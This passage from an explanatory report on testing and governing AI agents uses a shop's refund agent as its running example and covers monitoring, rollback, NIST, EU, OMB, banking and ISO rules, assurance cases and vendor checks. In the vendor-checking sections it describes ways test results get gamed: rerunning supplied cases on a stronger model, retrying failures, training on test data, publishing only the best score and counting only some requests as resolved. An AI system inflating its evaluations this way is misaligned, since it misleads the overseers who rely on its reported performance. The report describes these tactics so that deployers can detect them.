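The last row matters most. The agent has always handed claims above 300 over to staff, so its record doesn't show how well it would decide them. Someone at the shop will eventually cite that record as a reason to raise the limit to 500.

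A signed plan only helps if people follow it, and the shop's plan isn't backed by law as the FDA's version is. The shop's plan also covers only the changes that somebody decides to make.

### The FDA and monitoring without a planned change

Medicine has that second gap too. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that under the current quality rules, after release, a design change triggers new verification, but the performance of generative AI may drift without a design change. The FDA is still forming its views on how makers should monitor performance in real use.

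In a 2025 request for comment, which closed in December that year, FDA observed that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer look and how organisations respond to a decline in performance. FDA went further in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as a discussion paper, not guidance or policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper lists three possible kinds of monitoring: repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples, and watching for degradation or drift.

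The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. There is a good argument for this, since no test before release can cover everything people will type into an open-ended system. But control charts can be slow to detect a decline. If a clinic reviews 100 cases a week, a fall from 95% to 92% may go unnoticed for two months, and patients may be harmed in the meantime. The exchange makes sense for devices whose errors can be detected quickly and corrected. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

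Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also wants to know how device makers can detect and respond to vendors' updates to models the makers don't control, for example through contracts and technical controls. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October, the FDA made it a priority for the coming year to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and to draft advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

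The FDA is also paying ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to build a national system that tracks how clinical AI performs in hospitals (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). The system will draw on 12 months of data from hospitals' use of clinical AI. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and has had no central way to track them. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so there will be no results for some time.

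### Making a change and keeping a way back

The shop should first pin every version it can. It should request the model by its exact version, because the vendor can point a name such as "latest" at a new model. It should also store the prompt, policy text, tool code, test cases and judge's rubric under their own version numbers. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing or retiring a model. The vendor will eventually retire the pinned model, so the shop will still have to test a new one, but pinning lets it choose when.

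The next check is a regression suite, a stored set of cases that the shop runs before every change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The shop can reuse the paired cases from the pre-release test, then add a few requests of every type and every serious mistake the agent has made in live service. The shop can use the score on this mix to compare versions, but not to estimate live accuracy.

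Suppose the shop runs the old and new versions on the same 400 cases. They differ on 20, of which the new version gets 14 right and the old one gets 6. The new version is ahead by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 behind to 4.2 ahead. This shows that the new version isn't 2 points worse, but not that it is better. Somebody should still read the six cases that only the old version got right, because if five of them are in Spanish, the average has hidden a serious fault.

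Some of the 20 differences will be due to chance, and running the old version twice shows how many. If those two runs differ on 12 cases, the change probably didn't cause most of the 20.

Test suites also go out of date. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that when teams never refresh their test cases, scores stay good while real failures go undetected. The shop can add cases from its weekly reviews, which supply about 1,300 labelled requests a quarter. It should also keep the old cases so it can compare this year's agent with last year's.

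After the tests, the shop should roll out the new version in steps, as it did the first. It helps to make one change at a time. If the shop replaces the model and rewrites the policy text on the same day, and refusals then rise by a third, it will have to undo both to find out which change caused the rise.

Finally, the shop needs a way to return to the last version that worked. This means keeping the old model, prompt, policy text and tools together, because an old prompt may not work with a new tool. AWS describes teams that had never tested their rollback instructions and discovered during an incident that they lacked the permissions or that the stored versions didn't match. AWS sells tools for this work, but the shop can follow its advice to rehearse without buying them. The shop can switch back to the old version on a quiet morning, run the regression suite, and time how long it takes.

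Returning to the old version stops new errors but doesn't repair earlier ones. If the new version wrongly refused refunds to 200 customers before the alarm, the shop still has to find them in the log by version number and pay them. If the vendor has retired the old model, the only alternative may be to send requests to staff, so the shop has to keep enough people who still know how to handle a refund.

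## Building the checks into risk management and law

By now the shop has test scores, ledger checks, staff reviews and control charts. They help only if a named person looks at each result and has to decide what to do about it. Otherwise an alarm can go unread while the agent keeps making payments. Organisations assign these people and decisions through risk management, which the law requires of some organisations.

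### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, which are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's purpose and setting), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (responding to the results). Each function contains numbered outcomes, and eight of these outcomes cover most of what a deployer needs to show that a system works. The shop chose the owners and intervals in this table.

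| Outcome | The shop's evidence | Owner | How often | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 2.3: document the test design and why it measures the right thing | Signed specification and sampling plan | Head of customer service | Before testing, and after any change to the specification | Whether testing can start |
| MEASURE 1.3: involve people who didn't build the system | Blind review of a sample of decisions | Finance manager | Every release, then quarterly | Whether to accept the project team's figures |
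| MEASURE 2.3: measure performance in conditions like those of real use | Test scores with intervals, and results from shadow running | Test lead | Every new version of the model | Whether to begin a staged release |
| MEASURE 2.4: monitor the system in production | Ledger checks and the weekly review of 100 requests | Operations manager | Every run, and weekly | Whether to investigate |
| MEASURE 2.5: show that the system is valid and reliable, and document the limits | Comparison with staff, repeated runs and a list of untested conditions | Test lead | Before full release, and after large changes | Which requests the agent may handle |
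| MANAGE 1.1: determine whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | A one-page summary of everything above | Head of customer service | At each stage of release | Release, restrict or stop |
| MANAGE 2.4: be able to switch the system off | Record of the last rehearsal | Engineer on duty | Quarterly rehearsal | Whether to switch off now |
| MANAGE 4.1: carry out a monitoring plan that includes appeals, incidents and changes | Complaints, overrides, incident log and change log | Operations manager | Monthly | Repair, roll back or retire |

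The handling of lost parcels shows how the rows connect. In the test before release, the agent fell below the 90% minimum on lost-parcel cases. The test lead reports this result under MEASURE 2.3 and lists lost parcels as a known limit under MEASURE 2.5. Under MANAGE 1.1, the head of customer service releases the agent for everything else and leaves lost parcels to staff. The operations manager then enters the restriction in the change log and notes that it can be lifted once a new version meets the minimum on fresh cases. Without that entry, someone will probably lift the restriction in a busy week because nobody remembers the reason for it.

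The head of customer service wrote the specification and decides whether to release the agent, but also wants it to succeed because it saves staff time. The finance manager's review is a check on that interest. For MEASURE 1.3, NIST accepts either outside assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers, so a small shop doesn't have to hire an auditor.

Some less prominent outcomes are also worth the effort. MEASURE 1.1 includes documenting the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, such as a fraud method nobody at the shop has seen. MEASURE 2.13 covers whether the tests themselves work, and the shop gets evidence on this by planting errors in its reviewers' queue. Under MANAGE 2.1, the organisation considers workable non-AI alternatives.

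NIST's framework has no pass marks. An organisation that set a target of 60% could carry out all eight activities and record that it had met its objective. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and its Playbook lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so the numbering may change.

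### Binding rules for high-risk and government uses

Laws and standards on AI differ in whether they are binding and in what they require. A process requirement is a step an organisation must take, such as testing before release, while a performance threshold is a level the system must reach, such as handling 95% of requests correctly.

The EU AI Act sets detailed process requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A shop's refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, but an AI system that decides which of the shop's customers may pay in instalments probably would be, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

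Four articles of the Act deal most directly with effectiveness. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release.

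The provider therefore has to set a threshold, but the Act doesn't give the number. For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, such as toys, that certain other EU safety laws cover.

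US federal agencies already have binding duties under memorandum M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued it in April 2025. OMB calls a use of AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

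For these uses, an agency must test before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also complete an impact assessment that states the intended purpose and compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Somebody independent must review the use before an official accepts the risk. Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed these and the other minimum practices, and they must stop using AI that doesn't comply.

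Agencies can avoid the rules in two main ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them and they are of "limited scale and duration", but OMB sets no numerical limit. A pilot that an agency keeps extending could therefore serve many people before the tests become compulsory.

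### Banks after the 2011 guidance

Banks have managed the risk of bad models for longer than most organisations. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models banks use for tasks such as credit scoring. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that banks and their service providers relied heavily on it. Three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, but many articles on AI governance still cite it.

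The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps many ideas that a refund shop could use. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Validation normally comes before first use, but if an urgent need prevents this, the bank should limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely. The guidance also warns that a sound, accurate model can still be risky if somebody misapplies it, which is the same problem as an agent passing verification but failing validation.

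However, the new text leaves out generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. It is also unenforceable, so a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, though supervisors can still act if a bank breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

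Supervisors have since filled part of that gap. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it now calls "super intelligence", with sixteen components grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much power the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

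The OCC framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the framework creates no enforceable standards, but it shows banks what examiners might look for. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

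### ISO standards

Companies often ask suppliers for certificates, and the most relevant one here is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside auditor can certify that a vendor has one. The certificate doesn't show that the vendor's refund agent makes correct decisions, because the auditor examined how the company manages its work without measuring the agent's accuracy.

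The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals more directly with testing. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies existing ISO software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks (ISO, 2025). According to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a company that sells certification, it covers data quality, model testing and test documentation. Part 3 will cover verification and validation, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The edition that ISO (2026) describes is still a draft, which reached the approval stage in February 2026. Further parts cover red-teaming and prompt-based generative systems.

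ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. A shop could require a vendor to follow Part 2 and hand over the test records, which would be more useful than a certificate alone.

| Rules or guidance | Who should follow them | Binding? | Who sets the pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | No | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42119 | Any organisation | Only through a contract or law | The organisation |
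| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider |
| M-25-21, high-impact uses | US federal agencies | Yes | The agency |
| Revised US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No, and it excludes generative and agentic AI | The bank |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks | No | The bank |

None of these sets a general performance threshold, and it would be hard to write one. A system that is right 95% of the time might be a good refund agent but would be terrible at preventing double payments.

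The shop isn't a bank or an agency, so everything in the table is optional for its refund agent. It still has to obey consumer law, which concerns what happens to the customer, and good test records don't make a wrong answer correct. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

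### Progress of the TEVV standard

NIST has moved slowly on its planned TEVV standard. Its project page, last updated on July 30, 2026, still listed only a draft outline. A companion draft on documenting AI models and datasets for the public had reached its first full public version that month.

NIST still has to turn the TEVV outline into a full draft, revise the draft after comments and submit it to a standards body, whose members will probably change it again. The resulting standard will be a general framework for planning TEVV and won't give deployers specific test methods, sample sizes or pass marks.

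NIST reports repeated complaints that AI standards take too long to develop and that the process leaves out many of the people whose expertise it needs. It is hard to fix both problems at once because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST hopes to do so by collecting comments before the formal process starts.

The TEVV standard could also face the same objections as NIST's related drafts. Princeton University's objection would apply if the standard leaves repeated runs optional, and Marks's would apply if it lets organisations report a "pass" without further detail.

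### Assurance cases

An organisation that has followed a framework will have many documents, and a reader may struggle to see what they prove together. An assurance case organises them by stating a claim about the system, presenting the evidence for it, and explaining why the evidence supports it. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have long used assurance cases for safety, called safety cases, and the same structure works for effectiveness.

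Suppose the shop has finished its staged release and claims that version 7 of the agent correctly handles at least 95% of the refund requests it receives, excluding those for lost parcels. Five supporting claims have to hold.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reference answers are right. | Two experienced staff settled each one from the full records, without seeing the agent's decision. |
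| The sample represents the requests the agent receives. | Software drew 1,500 requests at random. |
| The agent did well enough on the sample. | It handled 1,455 correctly, or 97.0%, with an interval from 96.0% to 97.8%. |
| The agent in use is the one the shop tested. | The logs show version 7 throughout. |
| The shop will notice if performance falls. | Staff review 100 requests a week and plot the errors on a control chart. |

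If the answers are right and the sample is representative, the score applies to the agent's ordinary work. The whole interval is above 95%, so the agent met the criterion during the test. Because the same version is still running and the shop is watching for a decline, the result should still hold.

Now suppose an analyst discovers that the software drew the 1,500 requests only from closed cases. Requests in dispute stay open for weeks, so none of them could enter the sample. They make up 6% of the agent's requests, and a quick check suggests that the agent gets only half of them right. Its overall accuracy is then

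0.94 × 97% + 0.06 × 50% = 94.2%.

The agent misses the pass mark, even though four of the five supporting claims are still true. The interval from 96.0% to 97.8% is also correct, but it covers only closed requests. On these figures, the main claim is false if the agent gets fewer than about 64% of the disputed requests right.

Small doubts also add up. If each of the five supporting claims is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows why an argument that depends on many claims needs strong support for each. The shop should work next on the weakest claim, which is often the one about the sample or the reference answers rather than the score.

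It helps to have someone try to refute the case. That person looks for ways a supporting claim could be false, and the shop then either rules them out or narrows the main claim. After learning about the open cases, the shop could honestly claim 95% for undisputed requests and send the disputed ones to staff.

### Who tests, and who pays

The person who looks for flaws in the case needs some independence from the people who built it. Federal Reserve guidance calls this kind of review "effective challenge" and gives three conditions for it: reviewers need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior analyst who finds the problem with open cases but can't delay the launch has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

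Independent reviewers usually know less about the agent than the people who built it, and may spend weeks learning what the order statuses mean. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is sensible, but it also gives a company an excuse to let developers check their own work. A reasonable compromise for the shop is to let the developers run the tests while somebody else chooses the cases, decides the correct answers and keeps them hidden.

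Who pays for a test matters mainly because the payer may control what gets published. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 94%, and its vendor pays for five tests of 200 requests each. The best of the five scores will be about 96% on average. If the vendor publishes only that score, the report can mislead the buyer even if every number in it is accurate. The remedy is a contract, signed before testing, that requires the assessor to publish every result. Doctronic's own physicians produced the early results of Utah's prescription trial, so the later review by volunteer clinicians is an improvement, provided the volunteers can choose which cases to review.

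### Checking a vendor's claims from outside

A deployer rarely sees a vendor's code, model or training data. It can usually judge effectiveness without them, since it can see which refunds the agent pays. OMB requires agencies in this position to use other methods, such as sending their own queries to the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

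The first method is safer because a vendor that receives the test cases can run them on a stronger model, retry the failures or have an employee correct the answers. It could also train on them, and OMB tells agencies to make sure vendors don't rely on the test data for training.

The shop can use both methods together to check the vendor. It splits 400 new requests at random into two halves, sends one half to the vendor and runs the other through the ordinary service. Suppose the vendor reports 196 correct out of 200, or 98%, and the shop measures 184, or 92%. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% margin of

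1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/200 + 0.92 × 0.08/200) = 4.2 points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two halves were chosen at random. The vendor may have given the test special treatment, or it may have used a better prompt in good faith. The shop's own connection to the order database may also be faulty. The shop should ask the vendor for the transcripts and compare them with its own.

What the shop can check depends on its access. With queries alone, it can measure accuracy on its own cases. With transcripts and tool logs, it can also see why the agent failed. Information about the training data helps it rule out contamination. The shop's contract should give it the right to test the live service from an ordinary account, to receive the result of every test case rather than only the average, and to keep its cases out of training. OMB similarly encourages agencies to consider contract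 terms on monitoring performance and evaluating effectiveness.

The Federal Reserve's guidance applies the same principles to models that banks buy from vendors, even when the vendor keeps a model's workings secret. The bank should validate the model before using it and continue to compare its outputs with outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should also document and evaluate those changes.

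### A checklist for other people's evidence

These questions work for a vendor's brochure, an academic paper or a report from another department.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What job did the tested system have to do? | The score is for the model alone, or for a different job. |
| Which version did they test, and is it the one on offer? | The report has no version number or date. |
| Where did the cases come from? | The vendor picked them, or anyone can find them online. |
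| Who settled the right answers? | The answers came from the system's developer or from another model that nobody checked. |
| How many cases were there? | The report gives a percentage without a count or an interval. |
| Which cases did they leave out? | The total excludes hand-overs, timeouts or "invalid" requests. |
| When did they set the pass mark? | The pass mark first appears next to the results. |
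| What did they compare the system with? | The report has no figure for the present process. |
| Did anybody check the final records? | The system reported its own successes. |
| Who could have stopped publication? | The vendor paid for the test and chose what to release. |
| What did nobody test? | The report lists no limitations. |

A vendor's brochure might promise a shop an agent that "resolves 97% of refund requests". "Resolves" may mean only that the agent closed the ticket. If the 97% leaves out requests it handed over, and those were a third of the total, the agent resolved only about 65% of all requests. The shop could ask the vendor in one email what "resolves" means and which requests were counted. A vendor that can't answer probably hasn't measured what matters to the shop.

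### Do frameworks reward paperwork?

Critics object that organisations can satisfy frameworks by producing documents, whether or not their systems work. The wording of the NIST framework gives this objection some support. Ten of the thirteen outcomes under MEASURE 2 call for documentation, while only three require the organisation to demonstrate something about the system's performance, validity or safety.

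The worst outcome of such a system is a document that gives false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. They treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to test that assumption.

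There is also some evidence on how organisations comply with AI rules. The deadline for US agencies under M-25-21 was April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read agencies' public inventories of their AI uses.

The results were mixed. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and it retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories.

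Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to carry out the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. The changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency facing a deadline has a motive to choose the lower category, and outsiders can't judge the choice without seeing the agency's reasons.

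FedScoop's findings show whether agencies completed the required steps, not whether their systems work. For example, a filled-in field about testing doesn't show how many growths an AI tool for colonoscopies misses. Even so, the rule had some effect, because agencies withdrew systems they might otherwise have kept. The threat of having to stop using a system, which voluntary frameworks lack, probably helped.

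The best reply to the critics is that performance claims need paperwork too, such as the shop's dated specification and version logs. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that without measures like those in M-25-21, agencies cannot validate how well some of their riskiest tools perform.

The OCC had to tell small banks that its old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some bankers or examiners thought it did. The 2026 guidance gives banks more freedom to match the work to the risk, but it also lets a bank that wants to do very little do so with less fear of criticism. Outsiders may not find out until the bank's models fail.

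A better reform would keep the documents and add results to them. For each high-impact use, federal inventories could include the pass mark, the date the agency set it, the measured result with its uncertainty interval, and the result for the process the AI replaced. An agency that has done the required testing and impact assessment should already have most of these figures. Readers would learn more about an agency's testing from its failure to fill in these columns than from nine completed compliance fields.
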